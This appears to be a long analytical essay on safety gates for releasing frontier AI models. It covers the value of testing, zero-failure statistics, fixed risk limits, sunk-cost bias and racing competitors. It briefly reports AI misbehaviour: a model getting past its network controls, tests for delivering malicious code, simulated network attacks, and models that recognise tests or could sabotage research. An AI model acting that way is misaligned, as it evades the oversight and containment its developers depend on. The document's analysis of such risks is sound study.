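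Two tests can overlap this way because the same team wrote both, or because a model that recognises one as a test also recognises the other. In this example, the second test has to catch at least 64% of the dangerous models that the first one missed. An independent test that caught 65% of dangerous models would be more useful here than an overlapping one that caught 80%. A developer with one behavioural test should look for a different kind of evidence, such as the results of an attack on the model's safeguards, before adding another behavioural test.

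### What a test is worth

A test is worth something only if its result could change the decision. Its value, which economists call the value of information, is how much better the developer does on average with the test than without it.

For general release, the developer in the example would hold without a test, which gains and loses nothing. It would also hold after one pass, so one test alone is worth nothing. With two independent tests, the developer would release the 733 of the 1,000 models that pass both. The 729 safe ones each bring the benefit, and the 4 dangerous ones each do harm 100 times as large, so the net gain is 729 − 400 = 329 benefits. That is about 0.33 of the benefit for each model considered, and the pair is worth running if it costs less than that per model. The overlapping pair is worth nothing because the developer would hold even after both passes.

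*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* applies the same idea to medicine, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, testing isn't worthwhile, and above the upper one, the doctor can treat without testing. One test of the kind in the example can change the decision on general release only if the prior chance of danger is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. For limited access, the range is 1.2% to 31%, so a test worth paying for at one gate may not be worth paying for at the next.

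### Option value and the cost of delay

A developer that holds back a model can still release it later. Option value is the value of keeping that choice open until the developer knows more.

Suppose the invented model has passed the first test. General release would gain 100 units if the model is safe and lose 10,000 if it is dangerous, so releasing it now would lose about 143 units on average. The developer could instead run a limited trial, which would gain 5 units if the model is safe and lose 50 if it is dangerous. The trial would detect danger as reliably as the second independent test. It is worth about 4 units for the service it provides and another 40 in option value, because the developer can release the model afterwards if the results are good.

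Holding also leaves users without a useful product in the meantime. If the trial took long enough to use up 15% of the benefit of general release, the option would be worth 26 units instead of 40. If the delay used up 45%, the option would be worth nothing. Even then, the developer would have no reason to release immediately, because doing so loses money on average. Delay is a reason to skip a test only when going ahead without it is already worthwhile.

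After a model has passed one test at the limited-access gate, a second independent test would still improve the decision, but only if the delay used up less than about 11% of the benefit. If the delay would use up more than that, the developer should open the gate and monitor the model.

Delay could do great harm if advanced AI would save lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), says that for many of the settings Bostrom tried, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So even an argument for speed can support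 a gate before general release. The surgery comparison is also about whether the technology arrives in time to help people now alive, whereas a hold at one gate may delay one model by a few weeks.

### When a small next stage is the best way to learn

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which a developer learns about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting. Scaling up may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the technology's benefits. A small next stage is a cautious form of learning by doing. It makes most sense when the missing evidence can come only from real use, such as how customers will try to misuse a model.

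Waiting is better if the evidence will arrive anyway, or if developers can use the time to build better safeguards. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the second case and finds that the benefit of waiting depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan also separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of keeping the present one in use. A pause prevents only the first, so a developer that holds back a new model still has to monitor the old one.

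In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) analyses companies deciding whether to adopt AI and finds that a pilot beats waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works for an investment firm, also cites a warning that a sequence of decisions isn't automatically an option. To have an option, the company needs a credible right to stop, a limit on how much it can lose, and a real decision to make later.

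A small stage that can't be undone fails the second condition. Suppose the limited trial in the example gave a few testers a copy of the weights, and a leak would cause the full loss of 10,000 units if the model was dangerous. For simplicity, assume the weights are certain to leak. The trial would reveal danger just as well as before, but too late to prevent the loss. Instead of gaining about 43 units on average, the developer would lose about 148. The number of testers matters much less than whether the developer can withdraw what it gave them. The same problem arises when a small experiment lets a model act on outside systems.

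Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator and may ignore harm to others. Of the rules that give the best worst-case result, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to enforce later. This is a good theoretical argument for gates, but the regulator has to work out the right cap first, and the proof doesn't supply the probabilities.

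### What zero failures can prove

Testers often report seeing no failures, a result they can quickly convert into an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails at rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

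In 300 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. 300 clean trials can at best put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of such attempts. The runs covered only 100 different exercises, so if repeated runs of one exercise tend to end the same way, the limit is nearer 3%.

With 30,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000. If the model handles a million sessions a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 100 failures a day.

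Small samples leave a model's true success rate very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues list success rates for models attempting a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, and they put its success rate below 5%, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is rough for such small samples.) They treat a later result more carefully, giving a plausible range of 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts.

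The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the failure rate stays the same. Attackers break all three assumptions because they search for a request that works, then reuse and share it. A weakness that one random request in a billion would trigger could easily go undetected in 30,000 trials, yet work every time for someone who has found it. Attackers may also use more computing power than the testers did. In the network exercise, the success rate kept rising as the computing budget grew, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with no successes at one budget may succeed at a larger one.

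A long record without a disaster has a similar weakness. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that when a technology's harms are rare and extreme, people become more optimistic that it is safe the longer they go without a disaster. A clean record should lower the estimated risk only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have caused visible harm by then.

### If the probabilities are guesses

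No developer can look up the prior chance that its model is dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports disagreement about how an AI catastrophe would unfold and what numbers to put into each scenario. Expert estimates help only a little. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Nobody can check those estimates yet, and they cover AI use worldwide, so a developer can't use them as the prior for one model.

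*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, and that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions. This is a serious objection to treating 0.55% as a measurement. But if the loss would be 100 times the benefit, a developer that releases the model is acting as though the chance of danger were below 1%, even if it never states a number.

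The calculation is best used to find how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. After two independent passes, general release is justified for any prior up to about 17%. If the developer's advisers put the prior between 5% and 15%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If their estimates run from 5% to 40%, the developer should delay release until it has a third independent pass, which would justify release across that whole range.

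A developer can also require the estimate to be well below the limit before opening the gate. The EU's code of practice requires such a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and safeguards that fail. Companies' frameworks often leave it out, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

### If the possible loss is enormous

When the possible loss is large enough, the other factors in the calculation hardly matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and finds that even an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction can justify giving up a substantial share of consumption.

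In the invented example, a loss a million times as large as the benefit would require eight independent passes. A perfectly safe model would have only a 43% chance of passing all eight, and probably no developer has eight tests with separate blind spots. If the loss were infinite, no amount of evidence would be enough. The calculation could also rule out holding the model back, because someone could always imagine a tiny chance that the model would have prevented an extinction.

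People who take extinction seriously should expect to demand a great deal of evidence. But if a decision-maker can reach any answer by adjusting a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they don't have a usable criterion. For the most extreme harms, it is better to set a maximum acceptable probability in advance.

### If one group gains and another loses

In the medical version of the rule, the patient usually receives both the benefit and the harm of the treatment, and can refuse it. When an AI model passes a gate, the company and its customers receive much of the benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack that uses the model may receive none.

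A company that counts only its own losses, as in Boehm's calculation of how much to test, can therefore get a very different answer. Suppose the loss from general release is 100 times the benefit, but the company would pay only 5% of it through fines, lawsuits and lost sales. Its own loss would be 5 times the benefit, so it would accept a chance of danger of up to 16.7%. With a prior of 10%, it would rather release the model untested than hold it. A cheap test would still be worth running, but the company would release the model after one pass, when the chance of danger would still be more than twice the 0.99% limit based on everyone's losses.

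*Regulating Transformative Technologies* reaches a related conclusion with an economic model in which society learns about a technology's risks over time. In the model, the best path is gradual adoption, but firms that don't bear all the damage depart from that path.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Even a correct total of gains and losses doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. This objection also applies to holding, as Bostrom's argument implies, because people who are ill now may lose from a delay they didn't choose. The calculation can show the size of each group's gains and losses, but not how to weigh one group against the other.

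### Fixed risk limits

Other industries often answer these objections with a fixed limit on risk that an activity may not exceed, whatever its benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives several examples. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between those two figures until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

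Some risk limits tighten faster than the harm grows. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a one-in-10-million chance of one that kills 100. The permitted probability falls 100-fold for a tenfold increase in deaths, whereas keeping expected deaths constant would require only a tenfold reduction.

A fixed limit stops a company from seeing the result and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. It also protects people whose losses might otherwise be outweighed by a large benefit to others. In the invented example, the threshold rule would open the general-release gate after two independent passes, but a fixed limit of 0.1% would require two more.

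The limit still has to be sensible. Gan discusses a proposed cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would create about an 11% chance of catastrophe, and five such companies would create about a 45% chance if their risks were independent. Some limits may also be incompatible with other promises. In Gan's scenario, which relies on other people's judgments rather than measurements, a lab would need at least 17 months to bring the final model's risk under the ceiling, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety research.

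Applying a fixed limit still requires an estimate of the risk. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Nuclear engineers can instead use fault trees, which trace how component failures could combine into an accident, but a frontier model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide a scenario into steps and ask different assessors about each one. It recommends using limits to inform decisions, but not to settle them automatically, until risk estimates become more reliable.

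That recommendation goes too far, because an unreliable estimate below the limit is a poor reason to open an irreversible gate, though one above it is a good reason to hold. A developer can use the fixed limit as a condition that every model must meet, and the threshold rule to decide whether a model that meets it needs further testing. Ideally a regulator would set the limit, because the company profits from a loose one. Until a regulator does, companies should at least state their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one company 3% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and recommends that it express that maximum risk as a probability and a severity.

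## How sunk costs bias the decision to continue

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and can't be recovered. A decision should depend only on future costs and benefits, because sunk costs stay the same whatever the decision-maker chooses.

Money already spent on a project is gone whether or not the project continues, but people often cite it as a reason to continue. In 1981, while Congress was reviewing the funding of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", as Arkes and Blumer (1985) recount in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. Congress needed to know whether a finished waterway would be worth the remaining cost of completing it.

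An AI developer's sunk costs are largest at the late gates, just before it releases a model to the public. If past spending makes the developer reluctant to stop, it weakens the gates that protect the most people. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for the wider pattern of continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing.

### A training run that is 80% paid for

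In this invented example, a developer budgets $500 million for a training run. After it has spent $400 million, an evaluation finds that the unfinished model can break into well-defended computer systems, which nobody had forecast. Finishing the run would cost another $100 million. The finished model would bring in $600 million, but it would now need $100 million of extra safeguards, and even then it might harm people outside the company. The table shows the net result for two estimates of that harm.

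| Choice | Expected harm of $500 million | Expected harm of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the run for $100 million | Loss of $100 million | Gain of $200 million |
| Start the same run from nothing for $500 million | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $200 million |

If the expected harm is $500 million, the developer shouldn't finish the run. An executive who objects that stopping would waste the $400 million already spent is counting money that is gone either way.

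If the expected harm is $200 million, finishing is worthwhile, even though the developer would have been wrong to start the run had it known about the danger. The run is worth finishing because the remaining cost is small, and since that is a future cost, this reasoning doesn't commit the sunk-cost error. The two are easy to confuse because the $400 million the developer has already spent is also the amount it saves by finishing the run instead of starting again.

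Ignoring sunk costs can favour carrying on. Arkes and Blumer describe how Thomas Edison raised his lamp factory's output by 25% while adding only 2% to its costs, then sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost of making a lamp. His associates thought this was a poor idea, but most of that average cost was already sunk.

The developer in the example has a third choice, to hold. If it saves the weights, it can finish the run later for about the same $100 million, plus the cost of getting the chips back. Holding therefore preserves most of what the $400 million bought and gives the developer the option of deciding later with better evidence.

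All of this arithmetic belongs at a spending gate. A low finishing cost can't make up for a failed safety criterion.

### The main experiments

Research on escalation began with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Business students imagined that they ran a company's finances and chose one of two product divisions to receive an extra $10 million. They then saw how both divisions had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Other students divided only the $20 million, after learning that somebody else had made the first choice. Students gave far more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

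The company had spent the same $10 million in both versions, so sunk money alone can't explain the difference. Staw attributed it to personal responsibility. Someone who stops funding their own choice has to admit it was a mistake, while a newcomer doesn't.

Arkes and Blumer tried to isolate the effect of money already spent. They sold season tickets for Ohio University's theatre to the first 60 buyers at a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8, and later excluded six who had bought as couples. During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. All the buyers had tickets to the same plays, so the price they had paid seems to have influenced attendance.

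This result is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences were statistically significant only on a test that looked for an effect in the predicted direction, and they disappeared in the second half of the season. The size of the discount also made almost no difference, even though people who paid $8 had much less money to waste than those who paid $13.

In another of their experiments, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane when the competitor's was already on sale, and only 10 said yes.

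The gap is large, but some of it may be reasonable. The $1 million would finish a $10 million plane in the first version but pay for an entire, possibly worse, plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer checked this by raising the second plane's budget to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 said yes. But going ahead then cost ten times as much as finishing the first plane. Neither comparison matched both the remaining cost and the quality of the plane, so the low cost of finishing may explain part of the result.

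When Arkes and Blumer asked similar groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially, those who had already invested gave it a 41% chance on average, compared with 34% for the others. A similar effect at a gate would make the forecast more optimistic, and it would be hard to spot because nobody would need to mention the money already spent.

### Managers and failing products

Experienced managers make the same kind of mistake in experiments. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to continue with a failing new product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of them continued, depending on the condition. In a control condition, 14 of 41 continued. All 20 academic experts who were shown the financial information chose to stop.

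Biyalogorsky and colleagues then investigated why managers continue. Their 142 participants, about two thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, read about a company considering a $2.5 million investment in a new truck valve. Some participants made the launch decision themselves and were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. Others gave their boss anonymous estimates and then, in the scenario, worked on something else for two years.

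Seven people decided against launching, which ended their part in the experiment. Everyone else later learned that the valve had won a much smaller share of the market than expected because of an unfixable production problem. The company would make more by selling the equipment than by continuing. The researchers also excluded five people whose forecasts implied that they would have opposed the launch. Of the remaining 130 people, 68 (52%) still chose to continue.

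Participants who had started out optimistic interpreted the bad news more favourably, rating the valve's market share more highly than other people who saw the same figures. Participants also tended to decide that a factor such as market share was less important to the product's success if it had disappointed them, although nothing in the new information supported this.

At a safety gate, a team might respond to a bad test result by deciding that the test was never very informative. That is sometimes correct, but the team should have to show that it would have rejected a good result from the same test.

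Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that old beliefs drive escalation and that personal involvement isn't necessary for it. Their evidence about beliefs is good, but their evidence against involvement is weaker. Before controlling for beliefs, they estimated that making the launch decision more than doubled the odds of continuing. After they controlled for beliefs, the estimate was nearly the same but too uncertain to be statistically significant. Involvement may therefore still matter. The less involved participants had also studied the launch closely, so they weren't new to the project.

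Projects to develop novel products may be especially hard to stop. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone asked managers to make a go/no-go decision at each stage of a hypothetical project to develop either an innovative product or a small improvement on an existing one. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite this work as showing that innovative projects attract strong commitment and often keep their funding while they fail. A frontier model is an innovative product, so its developers may be more likely than most to continue a failing project.

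### How well the findings have held up

Staw's result has not replicated consistently. Singer and Singer (1986) found no escalation in the condition where Staw had found it, in which people learn that their own choice has failed. Some of their participants reduced funding for the failing division, while others split the money about evenly.

*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it. The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's students had justified their first choice in writing, which may have been important if escalation comes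 from a need to defend one's decisions.

Other results fall in between. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

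Results about sunk money vary too. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same people showed the usual bias in imaginary scenarios and the reverse when they made real decisions. Arkes and Blumer's explanation, that people hate to look wasteful, has somewhat stronger support. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three studies in which people had acted against their own interests to avoid waste.

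*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies from more than 35 years of research on escalation to compare its suggested causes. A pooled analysis is better than any single experiment at detecting a weak effect, but the pooled effects will look too large if journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones. A partial success in a preregistered replication is therefore stronger evidence than it may seem.

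People sometimes continue when they should stop, but nobody can reliably predict when they will or how strong the tendency will be. A developer should design its gates to withstand this bias without assuming that everyone who wants to continue is biased.

### When continuing is rational

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010 that it is often rational to consider sunk costs, because past spending can provide information, affect reputation and limit the funds that remain. These reasons all bear on future outcomes, so they are consistent with the principle that a decision should depend only on its future consequences.

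Past investment can provide information about the chance of success. Arkes and Blumer note that a long wait for a bus can be a reason to keep waiting, because the bus becomes more likely to arrive soon. Similarly, a developer that has tested an unfinished model for months may know far more about it than about any replacement. But what it has learned may also be a reason to stop, as it is in the example if the expected harm is $500 million.

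A company that abandons projects may lose the trust of its customers and partners. This is a real future loss, although a company that ignores its own safety gates can lose trust as well. If a manager's career depends on a launch, continuing may be rational for the manager but bad for the company. This would look like bias from outside, but the company would have to fix it by changing how it rewards people.

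Limited funds matter if the developer can no longer afford an alternative. With $150 million left, the developer in the example could finish the run but couldn't start another $500 million one. This is a good argument for continuing at a spending gate, but the fact that the company is short of money is no reason for people who might be harmed by the model to accept more risk.

An observer can separate most of these reasons from bias by imagining that another company received the unfinished model and all the test results for free, and counted harm to outsiders as well as its own profits. If that company would pay $100 million to finish the run, the original developer isn't continuing merely because of what it has spent. The new owner wouldn't inherit the developer's promises to customers, so the observer has to consider those separately.

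The observer can also check whether the company's records support the reason it gives:

| Reason for continuing | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Finishing is cheap | A current estimate of the remaining cost, including safeguards for the newly found danger |
| The work has produced useful information | A forecast that improved after particular test results |
| Stopping would damage the company's reputation | Specific promises to customers or partners, and an estimate of what breaking them would cost |
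| There is no money for an alternative | A budget showing which alternatives the company considered, including a hold |

Sunk-cost bias is more likely if the forecast improved only as spending rose, if people began to treat a test as less important after the model failed it, or if the decision papers mention the amount already spent. None of these signs proves bias, because a decision can be right even when the argument given for it is bad.

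### Criteria fixed in advance

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways to stop executives from continuing with a failing product. Neither better information nor asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch reduced the bias much. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some executives ignored the rule they had written. Bringing in a new decision-maker was the most effective method, slightly ahead of a predetermined rule that the executives hadn't devised themselves. No method reduced escalation to the level of the control condition.

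Somebody outside the project should therefore write the criterion, or at least approve it, before the results come in, and the project's leaders shouldn't be able to change it alone.

This evidence suggests that separate evaluators, though useful for other reasons, won't prevent escalation of commitment by themselves, because a decision-maker can still explain away the better information they provide. They would help more if their results had automatic consequences, for example if a failed containment test triggered a hold unless a different body granted a waiver.

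Another suggested remedy is to hold decision-makers accountable for how they reach a decision. *Deescalation strategies*, an experiment by Simonson and Staw, popularized it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, following its materials and procedure as closely as possible, but couldn't reproduce the original effects.

Teaching people about sunk costs doesn't seem to reduce the bias either. Arkes and Blumer described a choice between two ski trips that fell on the same weekend, one for $100 and a more enjoyable one for $50. Of 61 students taking an economics course that had covered sunk costs, 20 chose the $100 trip. Of 61 psychology students who had never studied economics, 22 did.

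### A new decider with old forecasts

Besides the executive experiment, there is some evidence from working organisations that changing the decision-maker helps. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) found conditional support for the idea in a functioning organisation. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but didn't eliminate it. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, records a mixed outcome for Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 test of this remedy, which used a version of Staw's experiment.

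The results may be modest partly because a new decision-maker often inherits the old forecasts. In the truck valve experiment, people who hadn't made the launch decision but had formed a favourable opinion of the product behaved much like those who had made it. Someone who takes over a gate and begins by reading the project's original business case may form a similar opinion, and so tend to see a bad result as a temporary setback even though they have no past decision to defend.

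A new decision-maker at a safety gate should therefore see the current test results and write down a risk estimate before reading any earlier forecast. Someone outside the project should prepare the summary of those results. An AI model that drafts the summary from the project's own documents would not be independent, because it would start from the old forecasts too.

It may be better to keep the original decision maker when the first decision was presented as a real option, meaning an investment that gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found that people who had seen the project described this way took later bad news more seriously and escalated less, so a newcomer had no advantage. A likely reason is that they had approved the first step while already thinking about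 what might make them stop.

This supports writing the conditions for stopping into the original approval. A decision-maker whose bonus depends on the launch would still have an incentive to continue, so a safety gate also needs a decision-maker with less to gain from launching.

### Staged budgets

Dividing a budget into stages limits how much a company can lose before the next decision, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the project. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examines how the phone maker Sony Ericsson funded projects that passed through gates, and describes how those projects escalated despite the gates.

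At the early gates, there was too much uncertainty for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing and less interested in updating the business case. If someone did revise it downwards, the project received more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. The same patterns appeared in data from a second company.

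This is some of the most relevant evidence for an AI developer because it comes from real gates rather than hypothetical investments. However, it covers only two companies, and some of the projects that continued after bad news may have been worth continuing.

If extra attention does make cancellation less likely, Cooper's red-flag system may be risky. Under that system, bad news triggers an emergency gate meeting, where senior people may naturally ask how to rescue the project. A developer can reduce this risk by pausing the work beforehand and starting the meeting by asking whether to resume it.

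Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, is less worried about staged investment, arguing that escalation is likely mainly outside unregulated, profit-making firms and that companies need flexibility about when to use their options. Sony Ericsson made phones for profit, so its experience counts against the first claim. The second claim is reasonable for spending, because a fixed deadline might force a company to drop a good project just before it pays off. At a safety gate, the developer can allow flexibility in one direction by letting a hold last as long as necessary but requiring fresh approval for every new stage.

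For the same reason, each stage's budget should cover only the work that the gate has approved. If a developer books the chips for the next training run, hires a launch team and promises customers a date before the gate meets, it has already committed to the next stage, even if its budget is formally divided into stages.

### What is known about AI companies

None of these studies examined a frontier AI developer or a decision about public safety, so the case that sunk costs distort AI companies' decisions at commitment gates is circumstantial and rests mainly on how much the companies spend. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, for example, give it a strong reason to keep releasing models that customers will pay for.

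Most of that money hasn't been paid yet, but a payment can be a sunk cost before it is made. If Anthropic can't cancel a computing contract, it owes the money whether or not it releases a particular model, so the payment shouldn't affect the decision at that model's gate. The decision should take into account the other work the chips could do during a hold, such as training a different model or serving existing customers. If there is enough of that work, a hold may cost much less than one would expect from the contracts. The fear of leaving chips idle could still influence the decision, because the wish to avoid waste seems to cause much of the sunk-cost effect.

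Large financial obligations also create pressure that isn't a bias. A company that has to pay $70.7 billion in a year needs income, and an executive who releases a model to avoid running out of money is thinking about future bills rather than money already spent. The release may be bad for public safety, but teaching executives about sunk costs won't relieve this pressure.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against the sunk-cost effect. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September after one of them got past its network controls. But neither decision was a hard test. The large run hadn't started, so there was little to write off, and the September pause let the company keep its models. Permanently cancelling an expensive model that was nearly ready for release would be a harder test.

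Staff accounts of pressure to launch would also be hard to interpret. An employee can report that managers wanted to go ahead, but may not know whether those managers were thinking about past spending, future income or competitors.

People who want a gate to open can also create sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the "trick" was to start building plants before opponents could challenge the licence, because nobody would stop the plants once construction had begun. An AI executive could do the same by announcing a launch date or signing up customers before the safety review. An auditor should therefore record both what the company committed before each gate and what it decided there.

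An auditor with access to old gate papers could test for the bias more directly. The auditor would look for similar warning signs that appeared early in some projects and late in others, and compare how often the company held projects in each group. If projects with late warnings passed more often, the auditor would check whether lower finishing costs or better safeguards explained the difference. Frontier developers train few models of the largest size, so one company might not have enough cases for a firm answer. Several companies could give their records to the same auditor, who could publish the combined result without revealing any company's secrets.

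## Whether to hold a gate when competitors do not

A company that holds a model at a gate gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. At a spending gate, this is an ordinary business disadvantage. At a safety gate, some developers argue that holding alone can be dangerous, because the companies that carry on may be the careless ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave this argument as its main reason.

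### The argument for conditional gates

The argument has three premises:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. A careful developer that stops alone loses influence over how AI develops.
3. The world loses more safety from that lost influence than it gains from having one developer fewer at the frontier.

If all three premises are true, a developer should hold at a gate only when its competitors hold too, or when it is so far ahead that it would lose nothing important by waiting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states the first two premises. The third needs the most evidence.

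Total risk depends on every developer, but how much one developer adds varies with the kind of harm. Someone planning a cyberattack will look for the most useful model with the weakest safeguards. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a careful developer's release gives the attacker little new and so adds little risk. But a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the chance that the developer's own model will break out of its training environment or sabotage the company's research. These risks add up across companies, and a developer can't excuse its own by pointing to competitors.

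Some invented numbers show what the third premise requires. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model, with catastrophic results. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 5.9%, and it falls to 4.0% if one developer stops. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk at each of the other two from 2% to about 3%. If the developer that stopped had a quarter of its rivals' risk, a rise to just over 2.2% would be enough.

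The argument is therefore much better for a developer that really is safer than the others. Unfortunately, a developer needs the argument only when it has failed its own safety criterion, which is a reason to doubt that it is so safe. (The doubt isn't decisive, since a company with strict criteria can fail them and still be safer than a rival that has none.)

How much influence a developer loses by stopping depends on how long it stops and what it stops doing. Holding at one gate for a few weeks is very different from leaving the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive describes today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well (Amodei, 2026). If he is right, a company that stopped training stronger models could still do valuable safety research on the ones it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he adds that Anthropic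 has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its example would still have some effect if it were not the leading company (Amodei, 2026). Both statements weaken the claim that a pause would end Anthropic's influence.

A pause may even give a developer influence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act.

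In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) considers defending against other people's AI the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, though not an excuse for recklessness. The need for defence is a fair reason to open a gate for vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but it only weakly supports general release, because that gives attackers the same model.

People who argue for conditional gates usually assume that competitors' speed is fixed. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's success encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If competitors would slow down a little when a leader does, stopping alone does more good than the invented example suggests. Nobody seems to have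 measured either effect, so a developer that relies on the third premise is relying on its own opinion of how important it is to the field.

### Every developer can say the same

Each company can believe that it is the careful one and that the others would do worse in its place. If they all reason this way, they all continue, including those that would prefer everyone to stop. At least some of them must be wrong that they are the safest, but none has an incentive to find out which.

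Conditional promises solve this only if some company acts first. If two companies each promise to hold a gate if the other has strong safeguards, and neither has them, both can proceed without breaking their promises. A company could avoid this by promising to hold on a set date if certain competitors agree by then to do the same. *Coordinated Pausing* examined another approach, in which several developers pause together if one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This way, no developer has to wait for proof that the others are already being careful.

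Whether such a scheme lasts depends on what the companies want. If each would rather hold as long as the others do, good evidence that the others are holding may be enough. If each would prefer to continue while the others hold, evidence will only reveal the cheating, and somebody has to be able to punish it.

### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Later versions called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

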